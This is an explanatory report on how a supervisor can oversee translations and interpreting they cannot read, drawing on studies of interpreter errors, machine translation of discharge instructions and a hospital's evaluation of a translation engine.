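# Overseeing AI Output That the Responsible Human Cannot Read or Verify

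## Being responsible for output you cannot read

Overseeing AI output usually means reading it and deciding whether it is good enough to use, but in many cases the person responsible cannot do that. A manager may approve code without being able to program, and a doctor may give a patient a page in a language the doctor does not know. Both are still responsible for the consequences. Hospitals have faced a version of this problem for decades, first with human interpreters and more recently with translation software, so medicine has a long record of how people supervise work they cannot judge themselves.

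In a typical case, an English-speaking emergency doctor is sending home a patient who reads only Chinese. The doctor writes that the patient has epilepsy with breakthrough seizures, meaning seizures that occur despite treatment. The patient should resume zonisamide and carbamazepine, and take clonazepam for one week as a "bridge", a short course that gives protection until the other two drugs take effect. Google Translate translates this into Chinese, and the doctor has to decide whether to give the translation to the patient.

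The sentence comes from real discharge instructions, the written directions a patient takes home. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed it to physicians who knew no Chinese and asked them to make that decision. When a human translated the Chinese back into English, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" and the third drug became "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians rated the error life-threatening. As Mehandru and colleagues point out, the writer of the text has to decide but lacks the expertise to assess the translation.

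In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) describe an instruction that told a patient to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, until a doctor had reviewed the test results. Google Translate changed "Coumadin" to "soybean" in the Chinese version, so a patient who followed it would give up soybeans and might go on taking the blood thinner. The same researchers found that the software had set a Farsi worksheet from left to right instead of right to left, and the first volunteer to see it could not read it. A doctor who knows no Farsi would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

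The patient is not much better placed to catch such mistakes. Unlike the doctor, the patient can read the Chinese, but does not know what the doctor meant. A garbled drug name may puzzle the patient enough to ask about it, but a smooth sentence about soybeans may not. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (2025), Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues quote a Mandarin-speaking caregiver on Google Translate: "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not."

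Doctors have practical reasons for using the software anyway. Taira and colleagues explain that most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone, and that many electronic record systems hold ready-made leaflets in several languages for common diagnoses. Directions for one particular patient, such as an appointment at the eye clinic at eight on Thursday, are harder to provide, and emergency departments frequently cannot order a written translation on the spot. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in it. If doctors refuse to use a translation they cannot read, the patient will probably get a page that the patient cannot read. Physicians' use of AI for translation is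 growing slowly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 18% reported using it, up from 14% in 2024.

### Supervisor, producer and qualified reader

The supervisor is the person who answers for an output and decides whether to use it, such as the doctor in the discharge case. The producer makes the output and may be an interpreter, a translator or an AI model. A qualified reader can judge the output against its source, as a trained bilingual translator can. Reading the output language well is not enough, because a reader like the Chinese patient still cannot tell whether the page matches what the doctor wrote.

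Translation refers to written text, and interpreting to speech or sign language. The doctors and families whom Ficerai-Garland and colleagues interviewed sometimes swapped the two words, but the difference matters for oversight. Someone can stop a translation, correct it or send it to a second translator before the patient sees it. The patient then takes it home and reads it with no doctor present. An interpreter's words reach the patient before anyone can review them, and nobody can review them later unless the visit is recorded, but the patient can ask questions during the visit.

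The two jobs also call for different training. Wu and colleagues describe medical translators as specialists in converting medical documents accurately, and medical interpreters as specialists in conveying speech in real time. Researchers define a professional interpreter as a paid interpreter who has had training or passed a language test, though the standard required varies between studies. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who interprets because they are available, such as a relative, a nurse or a clerk.

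### Who could check the output

A supervisor may go without checking an output for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason applies.

- **The supervisor could check but lacks time.** A bilingual doctor with a full waiting room may sign a Spanish translation unread. Translators who review machine drafts all day face a similar temptation. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest that the software should occasionally ask translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. The skill is there, and the problem is one of attention and workload.
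- **The supervisor cannot check but someone else can.** Translation is mostly of this kind. An English-speaking doctor will not learn Chinese by the end of the shift, but many people read both languages. The difficulty lies in reaching one of them before the patient leaves, and in deciding which outputs deserve that person's time.
- **Nobody can check.** A written account of what goes on inside an AI model, for example, may have no reader who can compare it with the thing it describes.

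Much of the thinking about human oversight of AI assumes that the supervisor has relevant knowledge. A physician who receives a doubtful diagnosis from an AI system can compare it with their own training and propose another. Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022), in *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, observe that this assumption often fails in translation, because people generally use translation software when they don't know the language.

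### How clinicians decided in 2022

Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians across the United States, including physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives, to find out how they coped. The interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and before the release of ChatGPT, when machine translation at the bedside generally meant Google Translate, so they are outdated as a guide to the technology. The researchers found participants through other participants, and 15 of the 20 worked in family medicine or in obstetrics and gynecology, while only one worked in emergency medicine. Because the sample was small and skewed, the interviews show how some clinicians reasoned but not how common each habit was.

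Clinicians preferred a professional interpreter when they had access to one and enough time. Whether they called one depended largely on how well they knew the patient's language and how much was at stake. Nineteen of the 20 clinicians had used Google Translate to check particular medical words in a language they partly spoke. They saw using it for a whole exchange as more of a last resort. One family doctor described doing so "out of sheer desperation" on early-morning rounds, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter of a rare language.

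Clinicians decided when to use translation software largely on the basis of legal exposure. They regarded an interpreter as mandatory when a patient had to consent to surgery, and accepted the software for simple questions about pain or nausea. They also tended to treat taking a patient's history as low-stakes, partly because it carried less liability. That judgment is questionable, since a mistranslated symptom or allergy can do as much harm as a mistranslated consent form. A kidney specialist explained the preference for an interpreter in complex cases in terms of blame more than accuracy: "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." Clinicians also complained about the uneven quality of interpreters, but an interpreter gave them some protection if a misunderstanding came to light.

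The software of 2022 has been replaced, but it is still unclear who is to blame when AI output is wrong. Physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 ranked clear liability frameworks first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) still lists as open problems who detects a mistranslation and who takes responsibility when it affects care. According to the paper, keeping a human in the process achieves little unless that person can detect and correct a serious failure.

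The clinicians in the 2022 interviews had found their own ways to get into that position. One obstetrician-gynecologist understood a good deal of Spanish and sometimes had to correct the interpreter, which made her worry about the languages she did not understand. With those, she watched for the reaction she expected, and if a patient showed no change after sad news, she wondered whether the interpreter had passed it on. She also compared how long she and the interpreter talked, and grew suspicious when one short sentence of hers took two minutes to interpret. Before important decisions, another obstetrician-gynecologist had the interpreter repeat back, every few sentences, what the patient had heard.

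Signals like these can reveal gross failures. If a patient doesn't react to bad news, the interpreter may have left something out, but a patient who is told the wrong dose won't look any different. A long rendering may contain advice the doctor never gave, or a careful explanation of an unfamiliar term. An interpreter who misunderstood the doctor will sincerely repeat the misunderstanding.

Several clinicians relied on teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. A family doctor whose clinic had no Marshallese interpreter mimed and drew the instructions, then had the patient mime and draw them back. Teach-back tests what matters most, whether the patient knows what to do, but it has weaknesses. Clinicians described patients who answered "yes" to everything, and some who told the physician that they understood and later expressed doubts to a nurse. When a misunderstanding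 did surface, clinicians had trouble telling a mistranslation from a medical term that the patient would not have known in any language. When an interpreter is involved, the doctor also hears the patient's explanation through the person whose work the doctor is trying to test.

Newer interviews suggest that these habits persisted. Ficerai-Garland and colleagues spoke with 22 pediatric clinicians and 20 caregivers between May and August 2024. One pediatrician used ready-made translations when the record system had them, and otherwise printed Google Translate output and hoped an interpreter could "vouch" for it. Involving an interpreter is sensible, because the interpreter may be qualified to check the translation. But the interpreter may not have time, and is a specialist in speech who is being asked to approve a written document.

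### Four sources of assurance

These habits and hospitals' more formal procedures rely on four sources of assurance, each providing a different kind of evidence. A supervisor can use any of them without reading the output.

| Source of assurance | Example in a hospital | What it can and cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's qualifications | An interpreter's certificate, or test results for a translation tool | They indicate how good the producer's work tends to be, but not whether today's output is right. |
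| A check of the single output | Review by a second translator, or back-translation (translating the output into English again) | It can expose errors in the page about to go to the patient, but only errors of a kind that the check is able to detect. |
| An audit of a sample | Qualified readers grade some of last month's translations | It can estimate how often such outputs contain errors, but not which of the unread ones do. |
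| The recipient's response | Teach-back, or a survey of patients | It can reveal that a message made no sense to the patient, but not that a message which did make sense was the one the doctor wrote. |

Hospitals can combine these checks. Lopez and colleagues propose that a language model draft the translation and a qualified translator edit it. Hospitals that already have a second translator review documents would keep that step. The hospital would also grade a sample of translations from time to time and ask patients, through surveys and advisory boards, whether the documents are clear. For the emergency department, Taira and colleagues recommend the simpler process of giving the patient the English instructions, having a certified interpreter go through them aloud, and using teach-back while the interpreter is still on the line. This process uses both the interpreter's qualifications and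 the patient's response, but it leaves the patient with nothing in their own language to consult at home.

Most of this assurance depends on qualified readers at some point. Someone who knew both languages had to set and mark the interpreter's test, and the second translator and the auditors are qualified readers themselves. The supervisor relies on their ability to read, sometimes for the page in question and sometimes for similar earlier work. Only the recipient's response requires no qualified reader, and it is weak evidence of accuracy because a satisfied patient may have received the wrong instructions. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in healthcare, notes that patients often report feeling reassured by even imperfect AI interpretation, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance.

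### Why medical interpreting is a good test case

People who approve work they cannot read seldom find out how often they were wrong. Medical interpreting is an exception, because researchers can record a visit and have bilingual experts compare what the doctor said with what the interpreter said. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, an exploratory study from 2026, used the same approach to test a voice translation app on speech from real clinic encounters.

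Experts can identify an error and also grade its possible consequences. The scale behind the epilepsy rating came from a 2015 study of interpreted visits and has five steps, from clinically insignificant to life-threatening. In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, three bilingual physicians applied it independently, considering whether a patient who read only Chinese would understand the sentence. They then met to settle their disagreements. Researchers who study interpreting similarly distinguish slips that make no practical difference from consequential errors, which could change a patient's history, diagnosis, treatment, understanding or follow-up. Such grades record what experts think an error might do, and usually nobody follows the patient to see whether it did.

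A recording also shows what the supervisor did. The doctor was in the room, heard both languages, saw the patient's face and could have stopped the conversation at any moment. If an interpreter leaves out a drug allergy and the doctor moves on to the next question, the recording captures both the error and the doctor's failure to notice it. Few supervisors of AI output work in such good conditions. A doctor who prints a machine translation at discharge has fewer cues, and someone who approves an AI system's work from a screen may have none beyond the output itself.

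## What recordings of interpreted medical visits show

### From a recording to a count of errors

Experts use a transcript of the recorded visit to compare the interpreter's words with what was originally said. They mark each error, sort it by type, and then grade its possible consequences.

In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) used this method on 32 visits they had recorded at a public hospital clinic in Northern California in the summer of 2005. All the patients spoke only Spanish. Professional interpreters handled five visits in person and 22 by video. The patient's adult child interpreted at four of the other five visits, and a nurse with no training in interpreting did so at the fifth.

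Two bilingual behavioral scientists coded the transcripts in "text units", stretches of speech that end when the speaker pauses or someone else starts talking. They gave each unit one code, either for an accurate rendering or for a type of error. Two bilingual internists then rated every error as clinically insignificant or as mildly, moderately or highly significant, based on how much it might affect the patient's care. They did not use a "life-threatening" rating because they saw no error that serious. None of the coders knew which kind of interpreter was in the transcript. When they disagreed, they went back to the tape if necessary and talked until all four agreed.

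The coders recorded only the worst error in each text unit, which could be a phrase or several paragraphs, so the totals slightly understate the number of mistakes. They also coded accurate renderings, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate. An error count alone can't show whether an interpreter was careless or just had more to interpret, because longer visits offer more chances for mistakes. Nápoles and colleagues took their code for accurate renderings from *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004), which split the transcripts of 13 pediatric visits into segments of continuous dialogue.

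### The types of error

The main studies sort errors into the same five types. The examples below all come from the California visits.

| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | A clinician said that the patient had no infection and that everything else looked good, then asked about surgery on his face. The interpreter passed on only the part about the surgery. |
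| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | A patient said he couldn't hear well and that his ears felt more plugged on some days than others. The interpreter added that he was deaf. |
| Substitution | Replaces a statement with one that means something else | A patient said, "They gave me a medicine." The interpreter said that they seemed to have changed her medicine. |
| Editorializing | Adds a personal opinion | A patient said she had never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter remarked to the clinician that this made no sense for diabetes. |
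| False fluency | Uses a wrong or invented word | A normal blood pressure of 100 over 60 became 100 over 610, which the interpreter also called normal. |

KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives a simpler example of false fluency, in which a speaker who doesn't know "oreja", the Spanish word for ear, says "ear-o" instead.

After reading their own transcripts, Nápoles and colleagues added another type, answering on someone else's behalf. When a clinician asked how often a woman had chest pain, the interpreter replied, without asking her, that she had had it for a week. Ad hoc interpreters did this in 16% of text units and professionals in about 1%.

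Omissions made up 65% of the 871 errors in the California visits. The internists rated only 6% of omissions moderately or highly significant, compared with 13% of substitutions, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for more than half of the serious errors.

The types also differ in how much a doctor who doesn't know the language can notice. A doctor can see that an interpreter has answered a question without speaking to the patient, and may suspect an omission when a long explanation gets a short translation. A substitution may give no sign. One physician in the study told a patient she could take two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours. The interpreter said every four hours, which could raise the patient's daily dose of acetaminophen from four grams to six. The Spanish sentence concerned the right drug, was about the right length, and had a number where the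 doctor expected one.

### Why a lower share of serious errors can mislead

The best-known figures on interpreter errors are percentages that are easy to misread. Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003), in *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters*, recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families, six with hospital interpreters and seven with ad hoc interpreters. They counted 396 errors and judged 63% of them consequential. In one case, the interpreter told a mother in Spanish to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children swallow, into her child's ears.

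The hospital interpreters' visits had more consequential errors on average than the ad hoc interpreters' visits, even though a smaller share of their errors was consequential. The hospital interpreters' six visits contained 231 errors, of which 123 (53%) were consequential, or 20.5 per visit. The ad hoc interpreters' seven visits contained 165 errors, of which 127 (77%) were consequential, or 18.1 per visit. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that families were safer with a hospital interpreter.

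Families with a hospital interpreter therefore experienced slightly more consequential errors per visit. Consequential errors made up a smaller share of their total only because their visits also contained far more harmless errors, 18 per visit compared with about five. That share indicates how serious a typical error is, but a patient's risk depends on the number of serious errors during the visit, which extra harmless errors don't reduce.

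This comparison does not show that relatives interpret better than hospital staff, because with six visits in one group and seven in the other, a single long or difficult visit could move either average. The hospital interpreters' total also includes errors that clinicians made when trying out their own poor Spanish. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 37 studies, reports that clinicians committed 76% of the false-fluency errors in visits with a hospital interpreter. In 58% of these errors by clinicians, the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone, and in the other 42% the interpreter failed to correct them. The clinicians interviewed in 2022 valued their partial knowledge of a language as a way to check the interpreter, but a doctor with partial knowledge may also be tempted to do without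 one.

Flores later led a larger study, *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences* (Flores, Abreu and Barone, 2012), of 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two biggest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters and 10 had no interpreter. The team counted 1,884 errors and judged 18% of them to have potential consequences. The share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. In Physician's Weekly, Flores gave the example of confusing tablespoons with teaspoons of medicine, which triples the dose.

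Several accounts treated these shares as numbers of errors. KFF Health News reported that ad hoc interpreters made nearly twice as many potentially significant errors as trained ones, and California Healthline's *Study Highlights Benefits of Trained Medical Interpreters* said that trained interpreters made half as many. Neither claim follows, because each percentage is a share of that group's own errors. *LEP patients best served with interpreter in ED* (2012), an article for hospital managers, treated the percentages as each group's portion of one common total, but the groups would then account for barely more than half of the errors together. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a recent meta-analysis, also mistakenly cites the 12% and 22% as evidence that professionals make fewer errors.

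The published totals allow a rough estimate of errors per visit, assuming that visits with an ad hoc interpreter and visits with no interpreter had about the same number of errors on average. The group shares then fit the overall 18% only if visits with a professional interpreter averaged about 34 errors and the other visits about 32. About four of the errors in a professional's visit would be consequential, compared with about seven in the others. The news reports may therefore have been close to the truth, although the percentages they quoted didn't establish it. The estimate is fragile because the researchers rounded their percentages, and in the worst case rounding could account for nearly all of the difference.

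The table compares the three studies. The per-visit figures are calculated from the published counts and percentages, and those for 2012 also depend on the assumption just described.

| Study and type of interpreter | Visits | Errors per visit | Share rated serious | Serious errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues (2003), hospital | 6 | 38.5 | 53% | 20.5 |
| Flores and colleagues (2003), ad hoc | 7 | 23.6 | 77% | 18.1 |
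| Flores and colleagues (2012), professional | 20 | about 34 | 12% | about 4 |
| Flores and colleagues (2012), ad hoc or none | 37 | about 32 | about 21% | about 7 |
| Nápoles and colleagues, professional in person | 5 | 25.8 | 3% | about 0.8 |
| Nápoles and colleagues, professional by video | 22 | 19.1 | 7% | about 1.3 |
| Nápoles and colleagues, ad hoc | 5 | 64.2 | 8% | about 5 |

In the California visits, by contrast, the share of errors rated serious understates the difference between interpreters. The internists rated 8% of ad hoc interpreters' errors as serious, compared with 7% of errors made over video. But the ad hoc interpreters made more than three times as many errors per visit, so their visits had about five serious errors instead of about one.

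Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable than comparisons within them, because each team defined serious errors differently. Nápoles and colleagues counted an error as serious only if the internists rated it moderately or highly significant. The average rating was 1.67, on a scale where 1 means insignificant and 2 means mildly significant, which implies that the internists rated around half of all errors as mild. Counting those too would have raised the serious share from 7% to between 53% and 60%, not far from the 63% in the 2003 study. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of emergency visits, reports that raters judged about half of all errors important. The paper attributes the gap between Flores's earlier and later figures to differences in who the ad hoc interpreters were. That may be part of the reason, but a change in the graders'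 threshold for a serious error could produce an equally wide gap.

### Training counted and experience did not

The 2012 study also compared professional interpreters by hours of training. Those with at least 100 hours made a median of 12 errors per visit, and those with fewer made a median of 33. Errors with potential consequences made up 2% of the better-trained group's errors and 12% of the other group's, a difference that Kwan and colleagues list as statistically significant (p = 0.03). Years of experience were not significantly associated with the number, type or potential consequences of errors.

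The problem with shares doesn't affect this finding, because the better-trained interpreters made fewer errors and a smaller share of those errors were consequential. Twelve errors per visit, with 2% of them consequential, would mean about one consequential error every four visits, whereas 33 errors per visit at 12% would mean about four in every visit.

However, the evidence behind the 2% is thin. The share was 12% both for the less-trained interpreters and for all professionals together. If each figure pools all of a group's errors, and if the researchers knew every interpreter's training, the better-trained group made at most about a tenth of the professionals' errors, or some 70. Two percent of 70 is one or two errors, so a grader who judged a couple of sentences differently could have doubled the figure. Interpreters who complete long courses may also have been more able or committed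 to begin with, so the comparison can't show how much an extra 60 hours of class would improve a given interpreter.

Flores was not surprised that experience made no difference. In *LEP patients best served with interpreter in ED*, Flores said that an interpreter who had worked for 30 years without training was "probably making the same mistakes over and over again". Mistakes are likely to be repeated because neither the doctor nor the patient knows both languages well enough to correct them. An interpreter who has misunderstood a medical term may use it wrongly for years without hearing a complaint. On a training course, someone who knows both languages can point out the mistake.

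A supervisor choosing an interpreter would therefore learn more from hours of training and language test results than from years of experience. The supervisor would learn little from the word "professional" alone. The professionals in the California clinic had passed oral and written examinations in both languages, but their 40-hour course was short by the 2012 standard. Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association pointed out in the same 2012 article that national certification programs had existed for only about 18 months and that the vast majority of interpreters had no certificate.

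### What the clinicians in the room noticed

In the California study, ad hoc interpreters got 54% of text units wrong, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. The study is unusually useful for the question of oversight because it also recorded what the clinicians thought of the interpreting. Shortly after each visit, the clinician rated the overall quality of the interpreting and how well the interpreter had listened, explained what each side said and helped them understand each other. The patient answered the same questions. Later, the two bilingual internists graded the interpreting from the transcripts.

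| Average rating, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) | Professional in person | Professional by video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician in the visit | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Patient | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Bilingual internists, overall quality | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Bilingual internists, conveying the clinician's meaning | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The clinicians in the visits gave the ad hoc interpreters the highest average score, although the differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.70). The internists who read the transcripts gave them the lowest. The differences in the internists' marks for overall quality fell just short of statistical significance, but the internists clearly rated the ad hoc interpreters worse than the video interpreters at conveying what the clinician meant.

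Both sets of raters were clinicians, and most of those in the visits were internists, like those who graded the transcripts. The transcript graders knew Spanish and had time to study the text. The clinicians in the room could see the patient's face, hear the tone of voice and follow the flow of the conversation, but they did not give lower ratings to interpreters who got more than half of their text units wrong.

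With only five ad hoc visits, the study may have missed a small difference in clinicians' scores, so it cannot prove that clinicians are unable to tell good interpreting from bad. But the difference in accuracy was large, and clinicians' scores were no higher for the more accurate interpreting. Nápoles and colleagues suggest that a busy clinician may be satisfied with having any interpreter. Lack of training may also have contributed, since half of the clinicians who answered the question had never been trained to work with interpreters.

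Patients also gave relatives and in-person professional interpreters the same average score, despite the difference in accuracy. They preferred the video interpreters, which the researchers suggest may be because the wait was shorter. A patient's satisfaction with an interpreter might reflect the waiting time or the comfort of having a daughter in the room.

So a hospital that asked its doctors and patients to rate interpreters would have missed the problem that the transcripts exposed. Satisfaction surveys can still show whether interpreters arrive on time and treat people well. To find out whether interpreters are accurate, the hospital needs someone who knows both languages to compare what the doctor and patient said with how the interpreter conveyed it.

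### How far the numbers can be trusted

The two Flores studies and the California study cover 102 visits, all with Spanish-speaking patients. None assigned interpreters at random. Staff at the California clinic thought it would be unethical to deliberately give some patients an untrained interpreter. The visits in each group may therefore have differed in other ways. A patient who brings an adult daughter may be sicker than one who comes alone, and sicker patients have more complicated conversations. Nápoles and colleagues adjusted for the complexity and length of the visit and for the patient's age and sex, but they did not record which interpreter worked in which visit, so one weak interpreter who took several visits could have affected a whole group's figures.

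Their adjusted results also contain a misprint. The paper gives the odds ratio for errors by professionals in the room, compared with ad hoc interpreters, as −1.25, but an odds ratio cannot be negative. It is one group's odds of an error (wrong units divided by right ones) divided by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The published number must be the logarithm of the odds ratio, for which zero means no difference. Converted back, it is 0.29, which means that the professionals' odds of an error were less than a third of the ad hoc interpreters'. The raw counts confirm this. Professionals in the room got 129 units wrong and 389 right, and ad hoc interpreters got 321 wrong and 269 right, which gives an odds ratio of 0.28.

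The paper describes professionals' odds of a serious error as significantly lower than those of ad hoc interpreters, but it reports a figure of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.05 to 0.92. Converted to an odds ratio, that is 0.94, with an interval from about 0.35 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with professionals having about a third of the ad hoc interpreters' odds or more than twice their odds. The study is good evidence that untrained interpreters make more errors, but it does not establish that professionals are less prone to serious ones. The estimate of five serious errors per ad hoc visit comes from only five visits.

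*A systematic review of whether the number of linguistic errors* (2024) covers seven studies, published between 1995 and October 2024, that compared professional and ad hoc interpreters working in person. The reviewers did not pool the results because the studies' methods differed too much. Professionals made significantly fewer errors than family members, but not significantly fewer than medical staff without interpreter training. The gap between professional and ad hoc interpreters tended to be wider for severe diagnoses, such as incurable cancer.

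The result for medical staff fits the idea that relatives struggle partly with medical vocabulary, which a bilingual nurse already knows. It could also come from small studies and a loose definition, since the review counted anyone employed as an interpreter as a professional, whatever their education or experience. The reviewers recommend using a professional first, then bilingual medical staff, and relatives or friends last. Because interpreters leave out less when they have less to remember, the reviewers also advise everyone in the room to use short, simple sentences, which a doctor can do without knowing the patient's language.

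Research on other languages has found errors that a simple count could easily miss. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* describes a patient who told the story of a painful shoulder in ten units of speech. The interpreter gave the clinician four, leaving out some of the details of when and where the pain occurred. The patient had also drawn out and stressed words such as "long" and "heavy" to convey how bad the pain was. The clinician could hear the stress but had no way of knowing which words carried it, and the interpreter's summary didn't convey it.

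*I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* gives another example, from dementia assessments in Sweden. A clinician working through a questionnaire on anxiety and depression asked, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter told the patient in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no, and the interpreter relayed the answer accurately. The reply would look ordinary to a doctor scoring the questionnaire, but the patient had been responding to a statement instead of a question.

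### From potential harm to actual harm

An error that graders call serious may still do no harm. A patient who is told the wrong interval between Tylenol doses may read the right one on the bottle. A doctor who is wrongly told that a patient has chest pain may examine the chest and discover the mistake. A patient who is told their blood pressure is 610 would probably recognize the error. None of the three studies followed patients after the visit.

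*Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters When Caring for Patients*, a review of interview studies, reports that few studies have demonstrated bad outcomes when relatives interpret. It also mentions recorded consultations with immigrants who had incurable cancer. About 10% of the consultations interpreted by relatives or health professionals could have led to a misunderstanding, but this figure doesn't show how many did.

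Studies of outcomes rather than errors mostly find that professional interpreters help, but the evidence is mixed. Kwan and colleagues cite a study in which 24.3% of patients without an interpreter at admission and discharge returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one at both points. Three other studies found no such link. Evidence Aid's summary *Professional interpreters can help in the care of hospitalized children* reports that migrant families were more satisfied with a professional interpreter or a bilingual doctor than with a relative or nobody, but it rates the certainty of that evidence as low or very low. *Effectiveness of interpreters and other strategies* (2025) concludes that professional interpreters and clinicians who speak the patient's language work better than other solutions, but that others may be good enough in particular situations.

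An interpreter's errors can end up in the medical record. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on staged visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten, but each repeated only two or three of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician. The clinician who signs such a note can correct a misreported instruction from memory, but knows the patient's history only through the interpreter.

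## Choosing who or what may produce the translation

Doctors in the California study rated untrained interpreters about as highly as professionals, although the untrained ones got more than twice as much wrong. A supervisor who cannot judge the work as it happens can still oversee it in advance, through qualification. People who know both languages test the producers, and the supervisor uses only those who pass.

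### What a qualification tests

Examiners who know both languages qualify a human interpreter or translator by having the candidate translate sample speech or text and marking the result. Other requirements vary. The interpreters in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* had proved their fluency in both languages and taken a four-week course in ethics, medical terminology and interpreting technique, but none were certified by the national board. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ordered written translations from an agency certified under ISO 17100, an international standard for translation services. All its translators were accredited by Australia's national authority, and a second translator reviewed each text.

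Translators described as "professional" vary widely in skill, as the finding about 100 hours of training showed, and the label "human translation" can also mislead. The agency that Li and colleagues hired told them it had drafted the Arabic translation with AI tools and then had a translator review it. The ISO standard allows this, so a hospital that pays for a professional translation may receive an edited machine draft.

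Hospitals have less guidance on AI translation. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* quotes researchers from Harvard and Stanford who found no detailed federal or professional guidance on how to run language-model translation. A hospital therefore has to design its own test. The closest equivalent to certification is to have qualified readers grade the software's translations of the hospital's own documents, separately for each language, without knowing which translations came from software.

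Hiding whether a person or a machine produced each translation keeps graders from marking down whatever they believe a machine wrote. Testing on the hospital's own documents matters because the instructions doctors actually write are often harder to read and translate than standard leaflets. Each language needs its own test because one product covers many languages, and good results in Spanish don't show that it can translate Somali, just as a Spanish certificate doesn't qualify an interpreter to work in Somali.

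### A hospital's test of a translation engine

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at Seattle Children's Hospital. The test used 34 discharge instructions that the hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, covering a range of diagnoses and specialties. Professional translators and an AI system each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the hospital's four most important languages after English.

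The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections, most of them 30 to 80 words long. For each language they recruited two translators who had not worked on the translations. The two practiced on six instructions, compared their grades and settled their differences. Each then graded about half of the sections, with the English alongside. The same person graded both the AI and the professional version of a section, so that a harsh grader would be equally harsh on both. Graders did not grade the two versions one straight after the other.

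The graders gave each section scores from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning and severity of errors. A severity score of 3 or lower meant an error could delay or impair care, or harm the patient. Martos and colleagues call these errors "clinically impactful". One translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube", instead of the nasogastric tube, before each feeding. Another warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation".

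| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI system and the professionals each had ten sections with a clinically impactful error. But patients take home the whole instruction, so the number of instructions with an error also matters. That number was eight for the AI system and four for the professionals. With 34 instructions, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The study is too small to show that the two are equally safe by this measure.

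Even the professionals' Chinese instructions contained at least one clinically impactful error more than half the time. A supervisor who insists on professional translation considerably lowers the risk in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali but does not remove it.

A high average score can hide frequent serious errors. The AI system's Chinese translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, yet 52% of the sections contained a clinically impactful error. Anyone who approves a system based on a test should ask for error rates as well as averages.

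The AI system was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a translation engine (a program built only to translate). The hospital had also considered a large language model, the type of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT. Its language staff preferred the engine after comparing two instructions per language, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content. So the Seattle results don't show how a language model would have handled the same pages.

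### How close is close enough

When a study finds no significant difference between software and professionals, the two may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test deals with this ambiguity. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They then calculate how far the software's average score falls below the professionals' and a 95% confidence interval, the range of true shortfalls reasonably compatible with the data. The software passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

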